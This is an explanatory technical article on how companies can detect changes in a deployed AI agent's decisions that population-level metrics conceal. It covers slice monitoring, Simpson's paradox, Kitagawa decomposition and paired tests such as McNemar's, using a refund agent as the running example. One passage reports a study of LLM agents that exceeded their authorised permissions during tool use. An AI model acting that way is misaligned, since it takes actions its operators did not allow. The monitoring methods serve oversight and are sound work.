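# Detecting changes in a deployed AI agent's decisions that overall metrics conceal

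## Deployed agents, their decision policies and the metrics that watch them

An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as calling a software tool or approving a request, over one or more steps. Most current agents run on a large language model (LLM), which reads the case, picks the next step and calls the tools to carry it out. Companies usually monitor a deployed agent through a few population-level metrics, which are single figures computed over all cases, such as the share it gets right or the share it approves. These metrics are easy to compute and read, but they can stay almost level while the agent starts to treat some kinds of cases differently.

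An agent that handles refund requests for an online shop can approve each request, refuse it, or escalate it to a human employee. Such agents are already on sale. *Amazon Connect launches Model Context Protocol (MCP) support* (AWS, 2025) describes an agent on Amazon's call-center platform that can look up an order and process the refund without human intervention. *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now* (Wheatley, 2026) describes a fuller version, in which the agent verifies the order, confirms that the wrong item arrived and issues the refund. It escalates only if the sum exceeds a limit the company has approved in advance or if the case needs human judgment. The same release includes tools for spotting agents that hand too many cases to humans.

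The agent's decision policy, written π(a | x), gives the probability that the agent takes each possible action a in case x. Here x is all the information the agent has about the request (amount, item, order history and the customer's message). For a $40 claim with a photo of a broken mug, the policy might be 95% approve, 4% escalate and 1% refuse.

The policy has to be a probability because an LLM can give different answers to the same prompt. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent identical prompts 20 or 30 times to two small models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, at temperature zero, which should remove deliberate randomness. The number of distinct answers still equaled 24% of the number of runs for one model and 9% for the other. However, Nicholson counted differences in the wording of single answers. A refund agent could phrase a refusal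 in ten ways and still refuse every time, so these figures probably overstate how often a decision would change.

### What an overall metric depends on

An overall metric averages the value of the agent's actions over the cases that arrive:

M = Σₓ P(x) Σₐ π(a | x) v(x, a)

P(x) is the share of requests of kind x, and v(x, a) is the score for taking action a on those requests. If v is 1 for every approval and 0 for everything else, the metric is the approval rate. If v is the probability that a is the right answer for x, the metric is accuracy. In *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts*, Giobergia and colleagues (2024) use a similar form for predictive models. They mark each case as positive, negative or neither, and divide the number of positives by the total number of positives and negatives. Cases marked neither are excluded, so the same fraction can also express rates over part of the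 traffic, such as the false-positive rate.

M therefore depends on which requests arrive, what the agent does with them and how the company scores the results. Suppose that 80% of requests are for less than $100, and that the agent approves 90% of those and 40% of the larger ones. The overall approval rate is then 80%. If larger requests grow to 30% of the total after the holidays, the rate falls to 75% even though the agent has not changed. If the mix stays the same and the agent starts approving only 15% of the larger requests, the rate also falls to 75%. Changes in opposite directions can cancel out and leave M unchanged.

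A change in P(x) is an input shift. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) calls this covariate drift and gives the example of a business whose customer demographics change. Concept drift is a change in the right answer for a given input. If the shop extends its return window from 30 days to 60, refusing an otherwise valid claim on day 45 goes from correct to wrong, so v changes. A new grader or scoring rule also changes v, but without changing the right answers. Behavioral drift is a change in π over time, whatever the cause.

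The literature uses these terms more loosely. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a survey, applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution of inputs and answers, including input shift. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) calls a change in the answers "real" drift and a change in the inputs "virtual" drift. Even with clear definitions, changes are hard to classify. The same paper classifies holiday changes in cardholders' spending as real drift and fraudsters' new tactics as virtual drift, but one could argue for the reverse.

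Classical drift monitoring was developed to detect input shift and concept drift around a model that stays fixed after training. Giobergia and colleagues open with the example of a model that predicts people's income bracket. When the pay of one group of women rises, the unchanged model begins to misclassify them. The standard detectors track the error rate and raise an alarm when it increases.

That signal has a known weakness even for a fixed model. Suppose the refund agent decides 95% of valid claims correctly and 70% of invalid ones. If invalid claims rise from 10% to 20% of the traffic, accuracy drops from 92.5% to 90%, and a detector may raise an alarm even though the agent decides each kind of claim as accurately as before. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) addresses this by tracking recall (here, the share of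 valid claims the agent approves) and specificity (the share of invalid claims it does not approve). A change in the proportion of valid claims does not by itself affect either measure. But a fall in specificity could still come from a new kind of fraud or from a changed agent. The owner of a conventional model can usually rule out the second explanation because they know the date of every retraining.

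### What can change an agent without notice

The owner of an agent often has no such list of dates. Many companies rent the underlying model through an endpoint, a network address that accepts requests and returns the model's output. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, point out that an endpoint can pass every check on uptime and speed while the model behind it changes. Several parts of the system can shift the decision policy:

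- The provider may alter the model's weights, the numbers that training sets. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) mentions fine-tuning (further training on new examples), distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and quantization (storing the weights at lower precision to save money).
- Someone may edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every case. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, recall three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok served users of X with a modified system prompt. The explanations were rogue employees in two cases and a bad update in the third.
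- Reasoning settings control how long the model works on a problem before it acts. A refund agent with a smaller allowance might skip the comparison between a claim and the customer's order history.
- Memory accumulates. An agent that keeps notes on past fraud could grow stricter without anyone touching it.
- Tools change under the agent. If an outside fraud-scoring service recalibrates its scores, the agent sees a different number for the same customer.
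- Serving hardware matters too. In December 2025 Leshin and colleagues' monitor flagged a change at Parasail, a company that hosts models, and Parasail's team confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed.
- Routing decides which server handles a request, and a fault can send some requests to a misconfigured one, as happened to Anthropic's Claude models in 2025.

We know only roughly how often the model behind an agent changes, and the evidence comes from LLM endpoints, not agents. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints from 10 providers and compared the probabilities that each model gave to possible first tokens (words or word fragments) of a reply. They found likely changes at a rate of 2.2 per endpoint per year at Fireworks and 0.8 at Chutes. The test is sensitive enough that it detected a single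 step of fine-tuning in the laboratory. A shift in the probabilities after "x" therefore shows that something changed, but many such changes may never alter a refund agent's decisions.

These are all differences between one version of an agent and the next, if "version" means the whole configuration and not just the model's name. Several recent papers use "drift" for something else, a decline within one long session. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) defines drift as beginning at step d if the run matched some task-faithful sequence of steps until then and no such sequence fits it from d onward. The agent may return to legitimate steps for a while and then stray again, so a check on one late step can miss the problem.

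An agent can drift in this way without having changed. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) reports on agents that exceeded their permissions during tool use, over four runs. The drift rate hardly varied between runs, with a standard deviation below 0.02 for every model, and tasks that showed drift at least once showed it in about 83–86% of runs. If x includes the session so far, overstepping late in a long conversation is a stable feature of π. The overall rate of overstepping would then rise if customers brought longer problems, which is an input shift. Memory that carries over between sessions makes an input shift harder to distinguish from a change in the agent, because what builds up in one session alters the next.

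*Agent Drift* (2026) reports a median of 73 interactions before an agent's drift becomes detectable. This figure is a projection from a simulation of 847 workflows, so it is weak evidence about deployed systems.

### Comparing periods when the right answer comes late

A monitor detects changes by comparing a current period with a reference period in which the agent behaved acceptably. The choice of each period affects what the monitor can find. Leshin and colleagues take a baseline sample of an endpoint's answers to fixed prompts, compare each later sample with it, and replace the baseline only once the accumulated evidence of a change passes a threshold. In their validation tests, nearly every change triggered an alarm at the next hourly sample, but a small cut in temperature, from 0.7 to 0.6, took 18 samples. If the baseline had been replaced every hour, the monitor would by then have been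 comparing the altered model with itself. However, an old baseline causes problems with live refund requests, because October's customers differ from January's.

A short current period gives quick warnings but may contain no example of a rare kind of request. If that kind makes up a share p of the traffic and requests arrive independently, a window of W requests contains none of them with probability (1 − p)^W, a formula that Prati and de Faria derive for rare classes. At p = 1% and W = 200, that is 13%. Real requests tend to come in bursts, for instance after a faulty batch of kettles, and the formula then greatly underestimates the chance that a window has none. In Prati and de Faria's simulation of bursty classes that made up about 8% of cases, 57.6% of 60-case windows had none, while the formula gives under 1%. Some software scores an empty group as zero, which looks like a collapse on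 a dashboard.

Measuring accuracy requires labels, meaning verdicts on what the right decision was, and these come late or never. A bank may take weeks to confirm that a transaction was fraudulent. In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) at American Express note that much of the research assumes labels arrive immediately after each prediction. Approval and escalation rates need no labels, so they are available at once, but they do not show whether the decisions were right.

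Prati and de Faria distinguish plain delay from selection. If the delay is unrelated to the agent's decision or the right answer, measured accuracy is out of date but otherwise sound. Selection is worse. When the refund agent approves a claim, the warehouse eventually opens the returned parcel and finds out whether the claim was honest, but when the agent refuses, there is no parcel to check. If the agent begins to refuse valid claims from customers who write in Spanish, the share of approved claims that turn out to be honest may not fall, and the company sees no new errors.

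A random audit of refusals fixes this, but it takes staff time and yields a smaller sample. Prati and de Faria also fill in missing labels with the model's own probabilities, after correcting them against the labels that did arrive. They concede that nobody can validate the correction for refused cases if those cases are never checked. For an agent, the audit seems safer, because the correction relies on usable confidence scores and was tested on classifiers, which are models that sort cases into categories.

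A confirmed change in an agent's decisions is not necessarily for the worse. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) notes that a model may invent fewer facts and refuse more requests at the same time. If the refund agent starts escalating every damaged-item claim above $300, fraud losses may fall while honest customers wait longer, and whether that is worse depends on what the shop values. Because a drift alarm cannot determine which changes matter or how much deviation to tolerate, a company must decide both for itself, as Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) conclude in *Test Before You Deploy*.

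An owner has three main ways to find changes that the overall figure hides. Per-decision monitoring compares or grades decisions one by one before any averaging, as when an employee rereads a sample of refusals. Per-slice monitoring tracks a metric separately in each of many slices, which are subgroups of cases that share features such as language or order value. Counterfactual monitoring estimates what would have happened if the agent's version, a feature of the case or the action had been different. For example, the shop could run October's recorded requests through January's agent, with the tools returning what they returned in October. Because the requests are the same, a difference in approvals larger than the agent's ordinary run-to-run variation would point to the agent rather than its customers.

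## How an overall figure stays steady while decisions change

Sorting the shop's requests into slices shortens the formula for the overall metric. If slice s holds a share wₛ of the requests and the agent's average score there is rₛ, then

M = Σₛ wₛ rₛ

An overall figure can stay almost level when an agent's decisions change because the change affects too few requests to move the total (dilution), losses in some cases offset gains in others (compensation), or the mix of requests shifts in a direction that hides the change. These mechanisms can occur together, and the arithmetic is the same for accuracy, approval rates and escalation rates.

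### Dilution

If the agent changes in only one slice and the shares stay fixed, the total moves by the slice's change times its share:

ΔM = wₛ Δrₛ

Suppose 2% of customers write in Spanish, and an update lowers the agent's accuracy on their requests from 90% to 60%, quadrupling their risk of a wrong decision. If accuracy on all other requests stays at 90%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 points, to 89.4%. In a month with 10,000 requests, the agent makes 60 mistakes on top of the usual 1,000. Chance alone typically makes the error counts of two such months differ by about 40, so the extra 60 would give little reason to investigate.

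A standard formula gives the approximate number of cases that a monitor needs in each period to tell two accuracies apart:

n = 7.85 × [r(1 − r) + r′(1 − r′)] / (r′ − r)²

Here r is the accuracy before the change and r′ the accuracy after it. The factor 7.85 corresponds to 5% significance and 80% power, so the test raises a false alarm in 5% of comparisons when nothing has changed and detects a real drop of the given size 80% of the time.

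For the total, r = 0.9 and r′ = 0.894, which gives about 40,000 cases per period. For the Spanish slice, r′ = 0.6, which gives about 29 cases. Only one request in 50 is in Spanish, so the shop needs about 1,450 requests in all to collect them. The formula is rough for such small numbers. The usual small-sample correction raises the figures to about 38 Spanish requests and 1,900 in all, which is still about a twentieth of the number needed to detect the change in the total.

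Halving a slice's share of traffic roughly quadruples the number of cases needed to detect its decline in the total, but only doubles the traffic needed to detect it in the slice. If 1% of requests were in Spanish, the shop would need about 159,000 requests per period to detect the decline in the total, but only about 2,900 requests across all languages to detect it in the Spanish slice (by the uncorrected formula). Checking the slice reduces the work even more if employees have to grade decisions by hand, because the shop can select Spanish requests and grade 38 per period.

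This assumes the shop knows which slice to watch. If it tests hundreds of slices, some will appear to have changed just by chance. A stricter threshold can prevent this, but then each slice needs more cases to detect a real change.

Averaging can also understate a decline in a large subgroup. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) examines a classifier that predicts unplanned hospital readmissions. When the classifier was moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which serves a different population, its accuracy fell by 6.1% on average but by 15.4% in a subgroup that made up 41.8% of the new hospital's data. If the subgroup's share was similar in both hospitals, its decline accounts for the whole average fall (0.418 × 15.4 ≈ 6.4), and accuracy did not fall for the other patients as a group.

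### Compensation

Dilution leaves a small trace in the total. Compensation need not leave any, because new errors replace old ones. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, count the cases that go from wrong to right (recoveries, R) and from right to wrong (regressions, G) when the same cases go through two versions of a prompt:

net change = R − G

churn = R + G

For example, two revisions might each produce a net gain of two correct answers, one by fixing two cases and breaking none, and the other by fixing ten and breaking eight. Their accuracy scores would be the same.

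Suppose that the shop keeps 1,000 old refund requests with known right answers and runs them through the agent before and after an update:

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 840 | 60 |
| **Wrong before** | 60 | 40 |

Accuracy is 90% both times, but churn is 12%, because 120 of the 1,000 decisions changed. Of these, 60 went from wrong to right and 60 from right to wrong. The 60 new errors may have something in common. If they are all honest claims from first-time customers, the shop has a new problem that doesn't show up in the accuracy figure.

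A steady figure can conceal more churn the closer it is to 50%. If accuracy stays at a, churn is at most twice the smaller of a and 1 − a, because each new error must be offset by a corrected one. That allows up to 20% churn at 90% accuracy but only 2% at 99%. A steady approval rate usually allows more churn than steady accuracy, because approval rates tend to be further from 0 and 100%. An agent whose approval rate stays at 80% could change its decision on up to 40% of requests, and one whose rate stays at 50% could reverse every decision.

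However, churn alone does not prove that the agent changed. An unchanged agent would also average 12% churn if it decided each of 375 cases correctly 80% of the time and the other 625 the same way every time. The shop therefore has to compare churn with the noise floor, which is the churn between two runs of the same version. Real changes in both directions also occur beyond that floor. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) ran each test item 50 times on successive GPT models and found one upgrade that raised average accuracy by 1.9 points but made results reliably worse on 8.3% of items.

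Churn in correctness requires known right answers. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying LLM systems, defines a drift statistic that does without them:

D = Pr[g(x) ≠ g′(x)]

Here g(x) is the type of outcome that the old version chooses for request x, such as answering or escalating, and g′(x) is the new version's choice. D also counts some changes that don't affect correctness. If the refund agent should approve a request but switches from refusing it to escalating it, both decisions are wrong, but the customer now reaches a human. But D does not change if the agent still approves a refund and pays $400 instead of $40. *RADE* therefore recommends using D with a task-specific measure of correctness, and treats a nonzero D only as a reason to inspect the requests whose outcomes changed, since the new outcomes may be better.

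Changes in whole slices can also offset each other, so a slight improvement in a large slice can conceal a severe decline in a small one. If the slices' shares w stay fixed, the changes in their rates r cancel out when w₁Δr₁ = −w₂Δr₂. Suppose that 10% of requests concern goods from outside sellers and the rest concern the shop's own goods. If accuracy falls from 90% to 72% on outside sellers' goods and rises from 90% to 92% on the shop's own, each 1,000 requests bring 18 more errors in the first slice and 18 fewer in the second, and overall accuracy stays at 90%.

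Monitoring each slice separately would find this, but it would miss regressions and recoveries that cancel out within each slice. If the 60 regressions and 60 recoveries in the table are spread in the same proportions over languages, sellers and order values, the figure for each of those slices also stays the same. The shop would then have to compare individual decisions to find the changes.

### Mix shift and Simpson's paradox

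So far the shares have stayed fixed. When they move as well, the total can rise even though the agent is getting worse at every kind of request. Suppose that the refund agent's results change as follows between January and October:

| | January | October |
|---|---|---|
| Simple requests | 450 of 500 right (90%) | 680 of 800 right (85%) |
| Complex requests | 300 of 500 right (60%) | 100 of 200 right (50%) |
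| All requests | 750 of 1,000 right (75%) | 780 of 1,000 right (78%) |

Accuracy falls by 5 points on simple requests and by 10 on complex ones, yet overall accuracy rises by 3 points because simple requests have become much more common. If simple requests had risen to about 714 per 1,000 instead of 800, overall accuracy would have stayed at 75%.

This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, can happen only when the slices' shares of requests change. According to the "sure-thing" theorem in Pearl's *Understanding Simpson's Paradox* (2013), an action that makes an event more likely in every subpopulation must also make it more likely overall, provided that the action does not change the subpopulations' relative sizes. Running the same requests through both versions, with each request kept in the same slice, therefore rules out the reversal, but it does not rule out dilution or compensation.

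The term "Simpson's paradox" is often used more loosely. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examines whether training a language model to be less biased in one respect makes it more biased in others. Its pooled analysis found no such spillover, but separating the results by context showed significant deterioration in ambiguous contexts for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability status. The paper relates this to Simpson's paradox, but dilution or compensation seems to fit better, because only some of the slices got worse. The evidence also comes from language models, not from agents taking actions.

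### Separating the agent from the mix

In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to divide the difference between two overall rates into a part due to differences in the rates within groups and a part due to differences in the groups' sizes. Demographers use it to compare death rates in populations with different age structures. For the shop, the groups are slices of requests.

Let wₛ and rₛ be a slice's share and accuracy in January, and w′ₛ and r′ₛ the same quantities in October. The change in the total is

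M′ − M = Σₛ (w′ₛ r′ₛ − wₛ rₛ)

How the 3-point rise splits between the mix and the accuracies depends on which is changed first. January's accuracies with October's mix would give a total of 84%, so the mix contributes +9 points, and the fall from 84% to 78% leaves −6 for the accuracies. If the accuracies are changed first, October's accuracies with January's mix would give 67.5%, so the accuracies contribute −7.5 points and the mix +10.5. Neither order is more natural than the other.

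Kitagawa's formula takes the average of the two:

M′ − M = Σₛ (r′ₛ − rₛ)(wₛ + w′ₛ)/2 + Σₛ (w′ₛ − wₛ)(rₛ + r′ₛ)/2

Multiplying out the brackets shows that this is exact. The products wₛr′ₛ and w′ₛrₛ each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel, and w′ₛr′ₛ − wₛrₛ remains. For the refund agent, in percentage points:

| | Within-slice change | Mix change |
|---|---|---|
| Simple requests | −5 × 0.65 = −3.25 | +0.30 × 87.5 = +26.25 |
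| Complex requests | −10 × 0.35 = −3.50 | −0.30 × 55 = −16.50 |
| Sum | −6.75 | +9.75 |

Changes in the agent's results within the slices lowered the total by 6.75 points, while changes in the mix of slices raised it by 9.75. Only the sum of the mix column has a clear meaning, because any share one slice gains must come from another.

*Same mortality change, different life expectancy change* (2026) describes the within-group part of the formula as the difference that remains when both populations have the same average composition, and the composition part as the difference that disappears. With 65% simple and 35% complex requests in both months, accuracy would have fallen from 79.5% to 72.75%, the same 6.75 points. A dashboard could plot this standardized accuracy next to the raw accuracy.

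*Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015), a history of these methods, recounts that in 1964 Kitagawa compared the choice of weights to economists' choice between price indices. An index can track the cost of what people bought in the base year or of what they buy now, and the two can give different inflation rates. For a monitor, the practical danger is switching between conventions from month to month. Singh and colleagues use the mix-first order for classifiers, which would give −6 for the refund agent, while Kitagawa's average gives −6.75.

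The within-slice part includes changes in the mix inside each slice as well as behavioral drift. If simple requests in October contain more borderline claims than those in January, accuracy on simple requests can fall with no change in the agent. A new return policy or a stricter grader can have the same effect. Finer slices reduce hidden mix shifts, but they leave fewer cases in each slice and don't correct for changes in scoring.

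A change in how data is produced can also be mistaken for a change in the cases themselves. In the readmission study, part of the subgroup's decline looked like an input shift, meaning a change in the patients. Singh and colleagues then found that the number of emergency-department visits had been extracted differently for the two hospitals. After they corrected this, the input-shift part was no longer significant. Similarly, recalibrating a fraud-scoring tool could make a refund agent's customers seem to have changed when only the tool had.

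The within-slice part of Kitagawa's formula can also hide changes that offset each other, because it is a weighted sum. In the example of the outside sellers, it comes to zero even though one slice lost 18 points and the other gained 2. A change in a small slice barely affects the sum, so the shop needs to look at the separate entries as well.

### The Berkeley admissions study

*Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, 1975) gives a well-known example of a misleading total. It analyzed 12,763 applications for graduate study at the University of California, Berkeley, in the fall of 1973. The university admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men and 35% of the 4,321 women. If both sexes had had equal chances, it would have admitted about 1,771 women. It admitted 1,494, a shortfall of 277 that chance could hardly explain.

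Individual departments made most of the admissions decisions, so "Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions: Data from Berkeley" looked for the departments responsible for the overall shortfall of 277 women. Of the 101 departments, 16 either had no women applicants or rejected nobody. Among the other 85, four admitted significantly fewer women than expected, with a combined shortfall of 26, and six admitted significantly fewer men, with a combined shortfall of 64. These departmental differences did not explain the overall shortfall of women.

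The explanation is that men and women applied to different departments. Women made up almost two-thirds of the applicants in English but only 2% in mechanical engineering, and they tended to apply to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. The paper illustrates the effect with two invented departments, "machismatics" and "social warfare". Machismatics admits half of its 400 male applicants and half of its 200 female applicants. Social warfare admits a third of its 150 men and a third of its 450 women. Each department admits men and women at the same rate, but together they admit 45% of the men and 38% of the women.

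The paper corrected for this by multiplying the number of women who applied to each department by that department's admission rate for all applicants, then adding up the results. This gave an expected total of 1,433 women admitted. The departments admitted 1,493, or 60 more. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, in either direction, about three times in a thousand. In the previous four years, the corrected difference had ranged from 4 fewer women than expected to 25 more, which is within the range of chance.

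Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, get a similar result by standardization. In the six largest departments, the raw admission rates were 45% for men and 30% for women. Weighting each department's rates by its total number of applicants of both sexes changed the overall rates to 39% for men and 43% for women.

The shop's comparison has the same structure, with January and October in place of men and women and kinds of request in place of departments. Bickel and colleagues also identify several limits of their corrected total that matter for a monitor:

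- Opposite biases can cancel out. If machismatics admitted 50 women too few and social warfare 50 too many, the corrected figure would be zero.
- A large bias in a small department hardly affects the total, and the department's own numbers may be too small to show whether it is biased at all.
- Searching many departments turns up extreme results by chance. The apparent bias of the department least favorable to women would arise by chance 69 times in 100,000 if one had picked that department at random, but about 57 times in 1,000 as the most extreme of 85.
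- Pooling several years gives small departments enough cases but hides changes over time. Over five years, the authors found two departments significantly unfavorable to women and two significantly unfavorable to men.

The last of these is an especially awkward trade-off for drift detection, since the change over time is what the monitor is looking for.

Their study also assumes that male and female applicants to the same department were equally qualified, which the authors could not test directly. The corrected total shows whether departments treated their applicants alike, but not whether women had an equal chance of graduate education. The authors thought that upbringing and schooling had steered women toward crowded and poorly funded fields. Anyone studying that wider disadvantage would want to keep the effect of department choice in the total.

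### When the slices give the wrong answer

Pearl argues that the figures alone cannot show whether to trust the slices or the total, because opposite readings of the same table can be correct depending on what caused what.

In one of Pearl's examples, 50% of patients who take a drug recover, compared with 40% of those who do not. But the recovery rate is lower with the drug among both men (60% compared with 70%) and women (20% compared with 30%). Men recover more often than women whether or not they take the drug, and they are also more likely to take it, so the drug looks helpful in the combined figures. The drug cannot change a patient's sex, so the separate figures are the right ones to use, and they show that the drug does harm.

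Now suppose that the two groups are patients with different blood pressure after treatment, with the same numbers in every cell. If the drug helps partly by changing blood pressure, comparing only patients with the same blood pressure removes part of the benefit. The total then correctly measures the drug's effect, provided nothing else influenced both who took the drug and who recovered. *The Simpson's paradox unraveled* (2011) likewise concludes that errors can arise when analysts ignore a problem's causal context and treat it as purely statistical.

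Pearl's test for a single grouping variable is the back-door criterion. If the shop wants to know how a new version of the agent (X) affects correctness (Y), slicing by Z gives the right comparison when X does not affect Z and Z blocks every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X. Suppose the shop installed the new version just before a holiday season that also brought in simpler requests. The season would then link the version to correctness through the type of request. Slicing by type would block that link, so in the January and October example the comparison within each type would be right, and the agent would have become worse.

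But exactly the same figures can describe an agent that has improved. Suppose that the shop slices by whether the file was complete when the agent decided, meaning that it had a photo, an order number and a description. The old version decides on whatever the customer sends. The new version first asks for anything missing. The same 1,000 requests go through both:

| Requests | Old version | New version |
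|---|---|---|
| 500 complete from the start | 450 right, complete | 450 right, complete |
| 300 that customers complete only if asked | 200 right, incomplete | 230 right, complete |
| 200 that stay incomplete | 100 right, incomplete | 100 right, incomplete |
| Total | 750 right | 780 right |

Accuracy on complete files falls from 450 out of 500 (90%) to 680 out of 800 (85%) because 300 harder requests have joined that slice. Accuracy on incomplete files falls from 300 out of 500 (60%) to 100 out of 200 (50%) because the easier requests have left. Both slices seem to get worse even though the new version does at least as well on every group of requests and gets 30 more right in total. Kitagawa's formula would again correctly give a within-slice change of −6.75 points, but anyone who took this as evidence of decline might undo a useful update.

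The shop can avoid this mistake by defining slices by facts the agent cannot influence, such as the language of the first message, the value of the order or the type of item. The agent partly determines whether a case is escalated, how many tools it calls and how long the conversation lasts, so accuracy within slices based on these is a poor guide to whether the agent got better or worse. Such slices are convenient because the agent's logs record the data automatically, and they can help explain how a change came about.

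Over time, the agent may affect even the features of arriving requests. If it keeps refusing valid claims in Spanish, some customers may switch to English or stop asking for refunds. The share of requests in Spanish would then shrink because of the agent, which violates the condition in Pearl's sure-thing theorem, and the drift would have caused part of the apparent mix shift.

Timing is not a complete safeguard either. Pearl shows that slicing by a variable the treatment does not affect can still mislead if that variable is a common effect of two other causes. Suppose the shop introduces the new version in some regions first, and a fraud filter treats both coming from those regions and showing signs of dishonesty as reasons to flag a request. Many flagged requests in those regions are then ordinary, while nearly all flagged requests elsewhere are suspicious. Comparing the two versions on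 flagged requests would therefore give the new version easier cases, even if customers are equally honest overall in every region. Singh and colleagues had a related problem, in which conditioning on a subgroup made irrelevant features seem to matter, so they first removed features uncorrelated with the model's errors.

If the shop can run both versions at the same time and assign requests to them at random, the difference between the two totals estimates the new version's overall effect without any adjustment. Slices based on what was known when each request arrived can then show where that effect is concentrated. If the shop instead compares January with October, the two versions may have handled different kinds of requests, so it has to justify its choice of slices with what it knows about its customers and its agent.

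## Experiments that put the same cases to two versions

Running the same recorded requests through the old and new versions of the agent rules out mix shift. Per-decision comparison then sorts the requests by whether each version got them right. Suppose that 1,000 requests with known right answers come out like this:

| | Right with new version | Wrong with new version |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with old version** | 828 | 72 |
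| **Wrong with old version** | 48 | 52 |

Accuracy falls from 90% to 87.6%. The table also separates the 72 requests the new version broke from the 48 it fixed, and an employee can read them one by one.

Nearly all published experiments of this kind test LLMs on single-turn benchmark questions (public questions with known answers). Many of them compare a model with a compressed copy of itself, not with its successor. Their methods are more likely to apply to agents than their numerical results are.

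### McNemar's test

To judge whether the new version is really less accurate, the shop can use a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It ignores the 880 requests on which both versions were right or both were wrong, because these cannot favor either version. If the versions are equally accurate, each changed result is as likely to be a regression as a recovery, like a coin toss. With G regressions and R recoveries, the test statistic is

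χ² = (G − R)² / (G + R)

and it exceeds 3.84 in about 5% of comparisons between equally accurate versions. For the table it is (72 − 48)² / 120 = 4.8, so the p-value is about 0.03, meaning that equally accurate versions would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time. A test that treated the two runs as separate samples of 1,000 requests would give a p-value of about 0.09, and the shop might dismiss the decline as chance.

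Pairing helps because requests that are hard for one version tend to be hard for the other, so much of the chance variation cancels out. For 5% significance and 80% power, the number of cases needed to detect a change of δ in accuracy is roughly

n = 7.85 × (churn − δ²) / δ²

When both versions receive the same requests and churn is 12%, detecting a drop from 90% to 88% takes about 2,350 requests. With separate samples, it takes about 3,840 per version. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compared paired and unpaired formulas on 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard. The unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one.

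The χ² formula approximates the exact coin-toss probabilities, which are easy to compute. The choice between them can matter in borderline cases. In Kotawala's example, two models are 0.46 points apart on 10,042 questions, and the p-value is 0.049 from the approximation but 0.054 from the exact calculation.

Both versions of the test assume that the cases are independent. Kotawala compared the top ten models on another benchmark and found that 4 of the 9 gaps between adjacent models were too small to resolve reliably with that number of questions. The count rose to 6 after accounting for the fact that results on questions about the same subject tend to be correlated. The shop's cases would also be correlated if 50 of its 1,000 requests concerned one faulty batch of kettles.

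With enough cases, the test can detect very small declines. In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) used a one-sided exact version, which checks only for degradation. When they stored part of Llama 3.3 70B's working memory at lower precision, its score fell by 0.3 points over about 20,000 questions (p = 0.025).

Kübler and colleagues also tested whether the largest drop on any single benchmark was greater than chance would produce. The two tests gave different results in one case, a smaller model whose weights were compressed to 8 bits. Its total fell by only 0.11 points (p = 0.21), but its largest drop on one of the six benchmarks was significant (p = 0.014). This could be a decline on one benchmark that was diluted in the total. However, they tried ten variants of that model, so one such result could also be luck.

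McNemar's statistic is zero whenever the numbers of regressions and recoveries are equal, whether there are 60 of each, as in the earlier refund example, or 400. This result is correct, since the two versions are equally accurate. But the test measures only net change, so a shop that relied on it would conclude that nothing had happened.

### Testing for equivalence

A high p-value also does not show that two versions are equally accurate, because a small test can miss a real difference. In an equivalence test, the shop chooses a margin m in advance, such as 2 percentage points, and assumes that the versions differ in accuracy by at least m unless the results rule that out. The standard method uses two one-sided tests, one against a decline of m or more and one against a gain of m or more. At the usual 5% level, this means checking that the 90% confidence interval for the change in accuracy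 lies entirely between −m and +m.

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a formula for the number of cases required. (This is not the Singh who led the hospital readmission study.) If the true difference is zero,

n = churn × ((1.645 + 0.842) / m)²

With 12% churn and a margin of 2 points, the formula requires 1,855 cases. Halving the margin quadruples that number. The formula gives about 60% power, not the 80% Singh states, because the versions pass only if both tests succeed and each test fails 20% of the time. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 gives 80% power and raises the requirement to about 2,570 cases. If the new version is 1 point worse, showing that it is within 2 points takes about 7,400 cases.

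Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found that none had declared a numerical margin for equivalence in advance. Singh also collected 1,707 comparisons between original and compressed models from public records. Most were too small to show whether the two models were equivalent. Among newer models from one vendor, 78% of comparisons neither showed a significant difference nor established equivalence within 2 points, compared with 69% among older community-made models.

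An equivalence test on accuracy can also miss changes that cancel out. In the earlier example with 60 regressions and 60 recoveries among 1,000 requests, the 90% interval runs from −1.8 to +1.8 points, so the new version passes at a margin of 2 points even though 120 results changed. Heavy churn widens the interval and makes the test harder to pass, but a large enough sample narrows it again. A team that cares about individual decisions would need a separate limit on churn, or a margin for each important slice.

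### The noise floor

The noise floor depends on how consistently the agent handles each request. If it gets a request right with probability 0.9, two runs of the same version give different results 18% of the time, because 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. For a request it gets right with probability p, the rate is 2p(1 − p), which peaks at 50% when p is 0.5. The floor is the average of this rate over all cases, so it is high when the test set has many cases the agent gets right about half the time.

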